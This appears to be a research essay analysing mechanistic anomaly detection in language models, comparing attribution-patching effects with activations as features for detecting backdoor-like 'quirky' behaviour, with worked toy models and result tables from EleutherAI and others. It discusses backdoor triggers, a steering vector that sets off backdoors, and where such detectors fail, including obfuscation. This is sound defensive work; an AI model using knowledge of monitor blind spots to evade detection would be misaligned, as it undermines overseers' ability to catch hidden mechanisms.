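Setting $u$ and $v$ to zero in turn gives effects of (−1, 0) if the model represents only the first statement as true, and (0, −1) if it represents only the second as true. If it represents both as true, the effects are (0, 0), because removing either one leaves the other to support the answer. A detector whose trusted examples all rely on the first statement might flag this input, even though the usual reason is still there and sufficient on its own.

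The opposite problem arises if the answer needs both statements, so that $S = uv$. When both are 1, removing either takes $S$ from 1 to 0, so the effects are (−1, −1). Their magnitudes add up to twice the output, so they can't be shares of the credit.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor heads have to work together, but they found that removing one head usually made little difference. This fits redundancy, in which the remaining heads are enough to set off the backdoor, better than it fits a mechanism in which every head is indispensable, since removing any head would then disable the backdoor.

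Language models can also compensate for damage as it happens, which researchers call self-repair. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy the right name to the output when it completes a sentence about Mary and John. When researchers ablate these heads, other heads that had contributed little take over much of the copying, so the measured effect of the ablation understates what the ablated heads were doing.

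When a backup component compensates for an ablation, attribution patching can still identify the component that produced the original output, even though it gets the ablation's effect wrong. Suppose the output is $S = u + b$, where the backup produces $b = \max(0, 1-2u)$. At $u = 1$, $b$ is zero and $u$ supplies the whole output. Setting $u$ to zero raises $b$ to 1, so $S$ stays at 1 and the true effect is zero. But the gradient of $S$ with respect to $u$ is 1 at $u = 1$, because a small change in $u$ leaves $b$ at zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −1.

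Effects are an unreliable guide to mechanisms because of saturation. When two redundant signals push the output onto the flat part of a curve, exact ablation and attribution patching both give each signal an effect of nearly zero. For example, if $S = \tanh(2(u+v))$ and $u = v = 1$, then $S$ is almost 1, but setting either signal to zero changes $S$ by only −0.035, and attribution patching estimates the change as −0.003.

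A detector can also miss a component by not measuring it. EleutherAI notes that patching attention heads could not have uncovered the important MLP edge in quirky models. Nanda recommends attribution patching for exploratory work and for narrowing down hypotheses. A researcher who finds a surprising result can then test other components, but a detector has to score each input from the effects it has measured.

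### How effects respond to ordinary novelty

Some kinds of novelty in the activations don't change the effects. Suppose the model also records a city's continent in an activation $w$, but never uses it to answer hemisphere questions. If all the trusted cities are in Europe and a new one is in Asia, $w$ may take a value that never occurred among the trusted cities, but its effect on the answer is still zero. Replacing one Alice-like name with another also leaves the effects unchanged if the later layers treat the two names alike.

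When the model does use a component, the component's effect can change even though the mechanism stays the same. If the right answer changes from "Yes" to "No", $u$ changes from 1 to −1. Replacing $u$ with 0 lowers the logit difference in the first case and raises it in the second, so the effect changes from −1 to 1. If the model is less sure about a hard question, $u$ might be only 0.4, which shrinks the effect to −0.4.

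Sign flips do little harm if the trusted set contains plenty of both answers, because the detector then learns that both signs are normal. They matter a great deal if one answer dominates, as with SciQ. Suppose 99% of the trusted answers are "Yes". The average of $u$ is then 0.98, and mean ablation replaces $u$ with that value. The table shows how many trusted standard deviations (about 0.2 each) the effect of $u$ lies from its trusted average of 0.

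| Input | Effect of ablating $u$ | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice-like, answer "Yes" | −0.02 | 0.1 |
| Alice-like, answer "No" | 1.98 | 10 |
| Bob-like, answer "Yes" | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary "No" looks extremely unusual, while the anomalous "Yes" looks normal. Mean ablation barely changes a component that is already close to its average, so the measured effect is near zero whether or not the model relies on that component. In this toy model, the effect of $v$ would still reveal the Bob-like input, because that effect is exactly zero on every trusted example. In a real network, where trusted effects vary for many reasons, a change of ten standard deviations elsewhere could easily outweigh the effect of $v$.

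Ignoring the signs of the effects would solve the problem if the replacement value were 0, because both answers would then have an effect of size 1. It doesn't help when the replacement value is 0.98, because the sizes are still 0.02 and 1.98. Activations vary too, since $u$ changes from 1 to −1, but the third premise requires effects to be steadier than activations, which they aren't in this case.

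EleutherAI's plots of a quirky Mistral 7B give some support to both sides. On the Population questions, activations halfway through the network differed clearly between the easy trusted examples and the hard normal ones, possibly because they tracked the size of the city. So activations respond to harmless novelty. But they also separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and more sharply than the estimated effects did at the same layer. On the Sentiment questions, effects distinguished true from false answers but did little to separate normal from anomalous examples until late in the network.

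### Harmless changes of mechanism

Even perfectly steady effects would not make every alarm a useful one, since some harmless novelties really are new mechanisms. ARC discusses this for a detector that works with explanations instead of component effects. Suppose a model predicts that a diamond will appear safe on camera, and that across the trusted set there are three reasons for this:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
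|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98% |
| A defence stops the thief | 1.5% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% |

The defender doesn't know which reasons are bad, only that bad ones are rare. ARC proposes picking a limit $\varepsilon$ above their total share and considering every set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. If any such set fails to explain a new case, the detector treats the case as suspect.

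With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a set of reasons must cover 99% of the cases, so it has to include the first two. The detector then accepts a foiled theft but flags tampering. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the first reason is enough, and the detector also flags the foiled theft. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence looks as suspicious as tampering. ARC describes this as anomaly detection that works too well.

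Component effects have the same limitation. If the model handles a new situation correctly with a component it never needed on the trusted set, that component's effect will be unusual, and a detector of unusual effects should flag it. So effects can at best separate new mechanisms from old ones. Deciding which of the new ones are dangerous takes further investigation.

### What effects can add to activations

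The most basic objection is that effects contain no information that is missing from the activations. For a model with fixed weights, the forward pass determines every gradient. If $a$ stands for all the activations on an input, the vector of effects is

$$E = h(a),$$

where the function $h$ depends only on the weights and the chosen replacement values. Any rule that detects anomalies from $E$ can therefore be turned into one that works on $a$: first compute $h(a)$, then apply the rule. The best possible detector that uses all the activations is at least as good as the best possible detector that uses effects. The same holds for gradients with respect to the parameters.

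In the toy model, the effects for Tokyo differ between the two names only because $g$ differs, and $g$ is itself an activation. A detector that recorded $g$ would get 1 on every trusted example and 0 on every Bob-like one. Effects looked superior because the activation-based detector was not given $g$. Similarly, EleutherAI's suggestion that activations may not differ can be true of only some activations, since the effects would be identical if all the activations were.

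Backdoored models seem to have a switch of this kind, and it is easy to detect from their activations. Yu and colleagues, who also compare the trigger mechanism to a switch, trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations at a single layer whether a prompt contained a trigger. The classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate from the first layer on. Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 attention heads into a single vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer set off the backdoor in 27% to 100% of prompts without a trigger. Subtracting it on prompts with a trigger cut the backdoor's success rate to 5% or less for all three backdoors in Llama, but only from 79% to 56% for one of those in Qwen. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples with and without the trigger, which an anomaly detector does not have.

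Effects could still be useful when a detector has no labelled anomalies. Such a detector has to use a simple rule such as the Mahalanobis distance, which treats every unusual direction as equally suspicious. Suppose it measures 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly shifts just one of them by 3. The squared distance averages 100 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 109 for anomalous ones. The resulting AUROC is only about 0.67, whereas a score that used the right feature alone would reach about 0.97. The full set of features contains the same information, but the other 99 add noise.

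Effects could act as a filter of this kind. If the later layers do not use some direction in a component's activation, the gradient in that direction is zero, so the effect excludes any variation along it. The detector thus gets information from the model's weights about which variation matters for the output, which it could not learn from the trusted activations alone. Keenan and colleagues also argue for looking beyond activations because detectors based on them are vulnerable to obfuscation.

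But the Mahalanobis distance can undo part of the filtering. It corrects for each feature's spread, so multiplying a feature by a nonzero constant doesn't change the score. If a component's gradient is the same on every input, weighting its activation by that gradient therefore makes no difference unless the gradient is zero. Effects can change the score only if they merge many numbers into one, as when mean ablation reduces the 128 numbers that a head in Llama 3.1 8B produces to a single effect, or if the gradient varies between inputs, as it does when $g$ changes in the toy model. The local outlier factor does depend on the relative scale of the features, so even a constant weighting can help there.

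Filtering out whatever doesn't affect the output may also discard the best evidence, including the clues that make activation-based detection easy. A name or trigger word can change the activations a lot, and much of that change may have no influence on the answer. For Tokyo, even the switch has no effect of its own.

Experiments suggest that effects provide partly different information from activations. Johnston and colleagues compared how detectors' performance varied across datasets and layers. The correlation was 0.97 between two scoring rules applied to activations, but 0.60 between an activation-based detector and an effect-based one. EleutherAI also found that attribution-based scores did substantially better than activation-based ones on the Sentiment questions with Llama 3.1 8B, although this was not the usual pattern.

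The argument gives a reason to expect effects to help a simple detector only when the model runs both computations on every input, in separate components without backups, and the switch between them is small compared with the other variation in the activations. The trusted set must also contain a fair mix of answers. If the switch changes the activations a lot, a score based on activations can find it directly.

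## From component effects to an anomaly score

EleutherAI built detectors from these effects and tried them on the quirky models. Johnston and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used attribution patching to produce features for anomaly detection before. In its simplest form, the procedure is:

1. Run a trusted prompt through the model and compute $S$, the logit difference between "Yes" and "No".
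2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient of $S$ with respect to every attention head's activation.
3. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of mean ablation for each head.
4. Collect the effects of all the heads in one layer into a vector.
5. Do this for every trusted prompt, and fit a scoring rule to the vectors from each layer.
6. For a new prompt, compute the same vectors, score each one against the trusted vectors from its layer, and combine the layers' scores into one.

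An online detector has to take the heads' averages from the trusted set too, since it has no other data. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so each prompt gives 32 vectors of 32 effects. The residual stream has 4,096 numbers per layer at every token. The same scoring rules work directly on those numbers. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the post that announced the work, calls detectors that do this "non-mechanistic baselines".

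### Splitting a head's effect into directions

Mean ablation gives one number for a whole head, so different changes inside the head can produce the same effect. EleutherAI's second set of features therefore resets one principal component at a time. With $g$ for the gradient and $u_k$ for the head's $k$-th principal component, the estimated effect is

$$e_k = -\big(u_k\cdot(a-\mu)\big)\,(u_k\cdot g).$$

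Suppose a head has average activation (0.5, 0) and gradient (0.4, 0.2), and its principal components are the two axes. An activation of (2, −1) gives effects of −0.6 and 0.2, and an activation of (1.5, 0) gives −0.4 and 0. Mean ablation gives −0.4 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

If a detector used all the principal components, their effects would add up to the effect of mean ablation. But each head in these models outputs 128 numbers, and EleutherAI keeps only the top ten components, which makes 320 features per layer. An unusual mechanism might work through a direction in which the head hardly varies on ordinary inputs. That direction would not be in the top ten, though it would still contribute to the effect of mean ablation. EleutherAI also tried using the size of each head's gradient as a feature, without multiplying it by a change in activation.

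### Probe shift

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, usually at one layer. For the detector in their original work on quirky models, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's answers on easy Alice examples, then looked for unusual combinations of the probes' predictions. Probe shift combines such probes with attribution patching.

EleutherAI defines it as the difference between an intervention's estimated effect on the model's output and its estimated effect on the output of a linear probe. If $P$ is the probe's output, the feature for one head is

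$$D = (a'-a)\cdot\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\right).$$

Only changes in earlier layers can affect a probe, so the detector intervenes on all the heads in those layers. A probe with 16 layers before it gives 512 features under mean ablation. Each probe also needs its own backward pass through the layers before it.

The toy model from the previous section shows why the difference might help. Its output is the correct computation $u$ for Alice-like names and the shortcut $v$ for Bob-like ones. Suppose the probe has learned to read $u$, so $P = u$.

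| Name | $u$ | Effect of ablating $u$ on $S$ | Effect on the probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice-like | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Alice-like | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob-like | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Bob-like | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

On trusted inputs the difference is zero whichever answer is right, so the sign flips that are a problem for ordinary effects cancel out. The difference becomes nonzero when the model stops using the computation that the probe reads. A real probe would match the output less exactly, so the difference would still depend somewhat on the answer.

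Johnston and colleagues describe probe shift differently, as an estimate of how much an intervention can reduce the probe's accuracy, and do not mention subtracting the effect on the model's output. The toy model needs this subtraction because ablating $u$ has the same effect on the probe under either name. Without the subtraction, the feature could only detect differences that arise before the probe's layer.

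### One cloud or several clusters

Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as fitting one Gaussian to the trusted set and ranking inputs by how improbable they are under it, so the distance suits trusted vectors that form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. EleutherAI also tried a version that measures the distance only along the top principal components of the features.

The local outlier factor allows for several clusters. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, proposed it as a measure of the degree to which a point is an outlier, in place of a yes-or-no label. It starts from the distance $d_k(o)$ between a trusted point $o$ and its $k$-th nearest trusted neighbour. The reachability distance of a point $x$ from $o$ is the ordinary distance $d(x,o)$, but never less than $d_k(o)$:

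$$r(x,o) = \max\big(d_k(o),\, d(x,o)\big).$$

The density at $x$, written $\rho(x)$, is 1 divided by the average of $r(x,o)$ over the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$. The LOF is the neighbours' average density divided by the density at $x$.

Suppose a detector measures a single effect, and its values on six trusted examples are −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. They have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. With $k = 2$, three new inputs get these scores:

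| New value | Position | Mahalanobis distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Inside a cluster | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | Between the clusters | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | Beyond both clusters | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The nearest neighbours of 0 are −0.9 and 0.9, so its average reachability distance is 0.9. The average for each of those neighbours is 0.15, so the LOF score of 0 is 0.9/0.15 = 6, the highest of the three. The Mahalanobis distance gives 0 the lowest possible score, lower than that of any trusted example.

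Effects that flip sign with the answer would form two such clusters. For $u$ in the toy model, the clusters lie at −1 and 1, and a Bob-like input has an effect of 0, between them. The two-cluster pattern is inferred from how the effects are defined, and EleutherAI's plots only partly support it. On the Sentiment questions, where the effects differed between true and false answers, the points did not form visible clusters in the early and middle layers.

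Even with two clusters, the Mahalanobis distance could still flag a Bob-like input through the heads that carry the shortcut. The gap between the clusters impairs detection most when the detector does not measure those heads.

LOF is weak in high dimensions because it relies on distances between points. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* that high-dimensional samples are all far apart, so an outlier may be no further from its neighbours than a normal point is from its own.

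EleutherAI's third online rule is an isolation forest with 20 trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a split value at random, dividing the trusted points until few or none are left to divide. An input that ends up alone after a few splits gets a high score, because a point inside a dense group usually takes many splits to separate. The method doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution or need an inverse covariance matrix. But each split uses only one feature, so the method is poorly suited to detecting inputs whose effects are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

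### Using the whole test batch

An offline detector can also look for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data. This can expose anomalies that are not extreme individually, because many inputs that are slightly unusual in the same way together increase the variance in that direction. Dong and colleagues designed the quantum entropy score to exploit this, and *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to find the poisoned training examples that teach a model a backdoor.

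The first step is whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that the normal data have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The detector then finds the principal components of the whitened test batch. Let $z_j$ be an input's coordinate along the $j$-th component and $\lambda_j$ the average of $z_j^2$ over the batch. If the batch were entirely normal, every $\lambda_j$ would be close to 1. The score is a weighted sum of squared coordinates:

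$$\tau = \sum_j w_j z_j^2, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right).$$

The weights add up to 1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly they favour directions with excess variance. At $\alpha = 0$ all the weights are equal, so the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of features. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the direction with the largest variance counts. The weights maximize the variance they capture plus a term that favours spreading them over many directions. The name comes from this term, the von Neumann entropy, which is a quantity from quantum mechanics.

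Suppose there are two whitened features, and the second is shifted by 2 in the Bob-like half of the test batch. Then $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 1 + ½ × 2² = 3. With $\alpha = 4$, the value Hayase and colleagues use throughout, the weights are about 0.02 and 0.98. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same Mahalanobis distance, but their quantum entropy scores are 0.16 and 8.84.

The advantage is larger when there are many irrelevant features. In the previous section's example, where an anomaly shifts one of 100 features by 3, the Mahalanobis distance gives that feature 1% of the weight. If half the batch is anomalous, the quantum entropy score gives it about 36%, provided the batch is large enough for the other variances to stay close to 1.

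An intermediate $\alpha$ is a compromise between detecting anomalies that share one direction and detecting anomalies that differ in several ways. Hayase and colleagues tested this on an image classifier whose training data contained 250 poisoned images with two different triggers. After they removed the 375 highest-scoring images, 69 poisoned images remained with $\alpha = 0$, 97 when the score used only the top direction, and 30 with $\alpha = 4$.

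SPECTRE assumes that anomalies are rare and that the defender has no trusted set. It must therefore estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data from a contaminated sample, and the guarantee for that estimate requires the clean data to be Gaussian. EleutherAI, following a suggestion by Erik Jenner, whitens with the covariance of the trusted set instead. But excess variance can then come from any difference between the trusted and test data, including a harmless one. Suppose that in the two-feature example every test input, Alice-like or Bob-like, also has its first feature shifted by 2 because the questions are harder. Then $\lambda_1$ is 5, and the first feature gets 88% of the weight although it doesn't separate the two groups. Measuring the variance around the batch's own average would remove the effect of this shift, but a harmless difference in spread could still produce excess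 variance.

The choice of inputs in the batch therefore matters. EleutherAI's first report and the later paper describe the batch as the unlabelled test set, which contains hard questions. EleutherAI's follow-up post instead describes training the detector on easy normal and easy quirky examples, which would remove the difference in difficulty from the batch.

EleutherAI tried two other offline rules on activations. The first fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test batch, and flags inputs that are much more probable under the test batch's Gaussian. The second starts from the same two Gaussians and repeatedly reassigns test inputs between them, refitting both each time, until the assignments stabilize.

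### Combining layers and kinds of feature

Scoring each layer separately keeps the number of features per score small. With 32 effects per layer, each covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries to estimate. But the detector cannot detect unusual combinations of effects across layers. For example, a head in layer 10 and a head in layer 20 might both have large effects on an input, each within its normal range, even though the two are never large together on trusted inputs.

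To catch such combinations, EleutherAI also concatenated the effects from all layers into one vector before scoring. For mean ablation, this gives 1,024 features and a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct entries. With fewer than 1,025 trusted examples, the matrix has no inverse, so computing the Mahalanobis distance requires a workaround, such as restricting it to the directions in which the trusted data vary.

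EleutherAI combined effects with activations in two ways. The first, which it calls merging, puts both into one vector and computes a single score. In principle, this can reveal an effect that is unusual only given the accompanying activations. But a layer's vector then has up to 4,096 activations and only 32 effects from mean ablation, so the effects may make up less than 1% of the directions that contribute to the Mahalanobis distance.

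The alternative is an ensemble, which scores the activations and the effects separately and averages the results. This stops the activations from outnumbering the effects, but it cannot detect unusual combinations of the two. If one score varies by hundreds between inputs and the other by only a few units, the first determines almost the whole ranking. Standardizing both scores on trusted data before averaging them prevents this.

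## Results on language models trained to answer in two ways

In the first detection results on quirky models, the probe-based detector of Mallen and colleagues distinguished hard Bob examples from hard Alice examples with an average AUROC of 0.95 over 11 datasets, using the best type of probe. It scored at least 0.994 on eight datasets and between 0.79 and 0.88 on Capitals, SciQ and Authors.

In those experiments, a detector could succeed by identifying the name alone. The same method did significantly worse when EleutherAI tried it with many Alice-like and Bob-like names. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for a simpler detector, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations. The extra names made it worse or no better on every dataset except Modular addition, and much worse on many.

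All the attribution experiments use this harder version, and there are three accounts of them. EleutherAI's first post covers Mistral 7B v0.1 and has the fullest tables. A second post adds Llama 3.1 8B. The latest account, an April 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues, covers both models and was a poster at a workshop on trust in language models. The first post and the paper give different averages for Mistral in some cases.

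### Which models learned the quirk

EleutherAI fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each dataset. For Mistral it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The limit on training ranged from 15 to 120 passes through the data, depending on the dataset, and EleutherAI kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples of both kinds. The models often got better at answering correctly first, which helped more with Alice-like prompts than with Bob-like ones, and only later began to treat the two groups differently.

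On some datasets the model started to overfit before it reached the second stage. The first post drops Authors and Capitals for this reason, which leaves ten datasets. The paper instead lists failures on Authors and Modular addition for Mistral, and on Authors, SciQ and Hemisphere for Llama. Its results section adds NLI for Llama.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded these failures from the results. But wherever the averages can be recalculated from their per-dataset tables, the published figures match only if the failures are included, apart from Authors, which has no table. This matters because a detector of unusual mechanisms should score about 0.5 on a model that has not learned a second way of answering, and a high score suggests that it is reacting to something else, such as the names. For example, activations score 1.000 for Mistral on Modular addition, which is one of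 the failures.

### Online scores on Mistral 7B

The table gives the first post's online scores, each combined across all layers. "Effects" are the estimated effects of mean ablation on each attention head.

| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Effects, Mahalanobis | Activations, LOF | Effects, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.975 |
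| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.993 | 0.900 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 | 0.885 |
| Squaring | not given | 0.942 | not given | 0.966 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.434 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.619 | 0.642 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.513 | 0.925 |
| Published average | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.849 |
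| Average without Squaring | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.846 | 0.836 |

The published averages are not like for like. Those for activations cover nine datasets and those for effects cover ten, because the post has no activation scores for Squaring. Squaring is one of the easier datasets, so it raises the averages for effects. The ten effect scores add up to 8.048 with the Mahalanobis distance and 8.486 with LOF. Taking out Squaring and dividing by nine gives

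$$\frac{8.048-0.942}{9}\approx 0.790, \qquad \frac{8.486-0.966}{9}\approx 0.836.$$

With the Mahalanobis distance, this widens the lead of activations over effects from 0.066 to 0.081. With LOF, effects go from 0.003 ahead of activations to 0.010 behind.

The LOF difference is too small to be strong evidence. If Modular addition is also excluded because the paper counts it as a failure, effects are ahead again, by 0.829 to 0.827. The Mahalanobis difference is more robust, with averages of 0.855 for activations and 0.786 for effects on the same eight datasets. With Mahalanobis distance, activations also score higher on eight of the nine shared datasets, though often by a modest margin. The exception is NLI, without which the averages would be 0.909 for activations and 0.775 for effects.

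EleutherAI tried other versions of the effect features. These are their averages over the same nine datasets:

| Features | Mahalanobis | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.846 |
| Effects of mean ablation | 0.790 | 0.836 |
| Effects of resetting ten principal components per head | 0.659 | 0.839 |
| Probe shift, with mean ablation | 0.835 | 0.839 |

Probe shift compares an ablation's effect on the output with its effect on a probe. With the Mahalanobis distance, most of its improvement over plain effects came from two datasets, Hemisphere (from 0.666 to 0.952) and Modular addition (from 0.815 to 0.960). It did no better than plain effects on Sentiment, where it scored 0.397.

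The principal components did badly with the Mahalanobis distance, partly because of how the layers were combined. On Subtraction, layer 28 alone scored 0.991, but all the layers together scored 0.505. Concatenating the layers before scoring lowered mean ablation's Mahalanobis average over all ten datasets from 0.805 to 0.755. An isolation forest on mean-ablation effects averaged 0.756 over the eight datasets for which the post gives a score, compared with 0.786 for the Mahalanobis distance on the same eight.

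For comparison, EleutherAI tested two scores that are not based on outliers among internal features. For the first, it trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping the probe would also respond to Bob's faulty reasoning. This score averaged 0.642 over six datasets, with 0.912 on Population but 0.408 on Addition. The second score measured how much the model's answer changed when the prompt suggested "no" and then repeated the question. It averaged 0.506, which is no better than guessing.

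### NLI, Sentiment and reversed rankings

NLI gives the strongest evidence in these experiments that simple rules can find anomalies in effects that they mostly miss in activations. Detection from activations was close to chance, at 0.568 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.513 with LOF. Detection from effects reached 0.908 and 0.925, and resetting principal components raised the LOF score to 0.939. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the activations' main directions of variation raised its score on activations only to 0.673.

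Sentiment shows the opposite. Activations scored 0.687 with the Mahalanobis distance, while effects scored 0.404, below chance. EleutherAI also calculated each score separately for the questions on which Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer and those on which they give different answers:

| Sentiment, Mahalanobis distance | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
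| Activations | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Effects of mean ablation | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.240 |

The effects gave a strong signal with the wrong sign on questions where the answers differ. A defender would most want to catch these questions, because Bob's rule gives wrong answers to them.

On most other datasets, effects did better when the answers differed. The table shows LOF scores averaged over seven datasets, excluding Sentiment, SciQ and Squaring.

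| LOF, seven datasets | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Effects of mean ablation | 0.911 | 0.960 |

Activations do about equally well whether the answers are the same or different. Effects score 0.05 higher when the answers differ, which is plausible for a feature defined by its influence on the output. But they still average 0.911 when the answers are the same, so they can pick out a Bob-like input even when its answer is correct. On Hemisphere, effects score 0.848 when the answers are the same and 0.940 when they differ. On SciQ, as on Sentiment, effects do worse when the answers differ, falling from 0.552 to 0.381. Activations with LOF fall even further on SciQ, from 0.520 to 0.296, so effects are not the only feature that can produce reversed rankings.

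Single layers sometimes did much better than all the layers combined. On Sentiment, principal-component effects with LOF scored 0.817 at layer 25, and 0.936 on questions with different answers, but only 0.552 with all the layers together. The late layers evidently contain a usable signal that is obscured when the other layers are included. EleutherAI chose layer 25 because it had the highest average AUROC across the datasets, but calculating AUROC requires labelled anomalies, so a defender would have to choose the layer some other way.

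Detectors using activations often worked well only when the layers were combined. On Population, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.635 over single layers but reached 1.000 with the layers combined. Probe shift depended less on combining layers, averaging 0.932 over single layers on Population and 0.948 with them combined. EleutherAI regards this insensitivity to the layer as an advantage of probe shift, although probe shift's best scores were usually lower.

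### Offline scores on Mistral 7B

Activations led by a wider margin with offline detectors, which can also use the unlabelled test inputs. In the first post, activations averaged 0.936 with the quantum entropy score, which gives extra weight to directions in which the test inputs vary unusually. The best plain effect features, those based on principal components, averaged 0.840. The activation average again omits the Squaring dataset, and omitting it from the effect average too lowers that average to about 0.831.

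| Dataset | Activations | Effects of resetting principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.639 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.645 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.960 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.572 |

Access to the test batch improved detection with activations mostly on the datasets where it had been weak. Compared with the online Mahalanobis distance, performance rose from 0.687 to 0.975 on Sentiment and from 0.568 to 0.814 on NLI. Effects still performed better on NLI, but activations were no longer near chance. On both datasets, the activations therefore contained information about Bob-like prompts that the online distance had not captured.

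Effects gained much less. Their offline average of 0.831 is slightly below the 0.839 that the same principal-component features achieved online with LOF. Probe shift did a little better offline, reaching 0.849 when EleutherAI concatenated the layers and did not use squaring, but this is well below 0.936.

Results for two other offline rules confirm that much depends on the scoring rule and that a detector does not automatically benefit from seeing more data. In the paper, the likelihood comparison between two Gaussians averaged 0.828 on activations, and the version that keeps refitting them averaged 0.778, both below the online LOF score of 0.846.

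### The 2025 figures and Llama 3.1 8B

The paper gives these averages for the two models. The third column excludes Squaring from the Mistral results because the paper has no Mistral activation scores for that dataset either.

| Detector | Mistral, published | Mistral, without Squaring | Llama, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.816 (assumed) | 0.741 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.762 |
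| Effects, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.814 | 0.639 |
| Effects, LOF | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.791 |

For Mistral, activations no longer have the clear advantage over effects that they had with the Mahalanobis distance in the first post. Their average is 0.816 instead of 0.871, while the average for effects has risen from 0.805 to 0.827. The paper's tables omit the combined-layer scores behind the 0.816, so readers cannot check which datasets it covers. If it leaves out Squaring, as the LOF average does, activations and effects are nearly equal. Some individual scores also changed a lot. On Hemisphere, the score for effects with the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.666 to 0.814. The paper's results for Mistral therefore support a more cautious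 conclusion than the post's, which is that effects were about as good as activations online but no better on average.

On Llama the comparison is cleaner, because the tables cover the same ten datasets for both kinds of feature. Effects with the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.639, against 0.741 for activations. With LOF the difference was smaller, 0.730 against 0.762. Splitting the averages by type of task shows how uneven the results were:

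| Detector on Llama | Five arithmetic datasets | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Effects, Mahalanobis | 0.821 | 0.458 |
| Effects, LOF | 0.932 | 0.528 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.942 | 0.531 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 1.000 | 0.581 |

Every method did well on arithmetic but averaged close to chance on everything else. The detectors may have done poorly on NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere because Llama had not properly learned to answer in two ways on those datasets. Without those three, the Mahalanobis averages are 0.857 for activations and 0.703 for effects, and the LOF averages are 0.843 for activations, 0.829 for effects and 0.848 for probe shift. But Llama did learn the quirk on Population, where activations scored only 0.491 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.581 with LOF, and effects scored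 0.498 and 0.479. With Mistral, the same activation-based detectors had been nearly perfect on Population.

Llama had also learned the quirk on Sentiment, where effects came out ahead, though only with some scoring rules:

| Llama on Sentiment | Mahalanobis | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.541 | 0.488 |
| Effects of mean ablation | 0.322 | 0.659 |
| Probe shift | not given | 0.741 |

The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. Offline, the quantum entropy score on activations reached 0.789, higher than probe shift. Plain effects with the Mahalanobis distance did worse than every other detector in the table, although they scored 0.809 on layer 31 alone.

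How well effects worked on Sentiment and NLI also depended on the model. On Mistral, effects were far better than activations on NLI but worse on Sentiment. On Llama, effects were better than activations on Sentiment but useless on NLI, where the quirk was missing. A defender could not have used the Mistral results to choose features for Llama.

### How similarly the detectors behave

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by plotting their AUROCs against each other, with one point for each dataset and layer. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in one detector's AUROCs explained by a linear fit to the other's.

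| Compared with activations, Mahalanobis | $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, LOF | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Effects, LOF | 0.60 | 0.36 |

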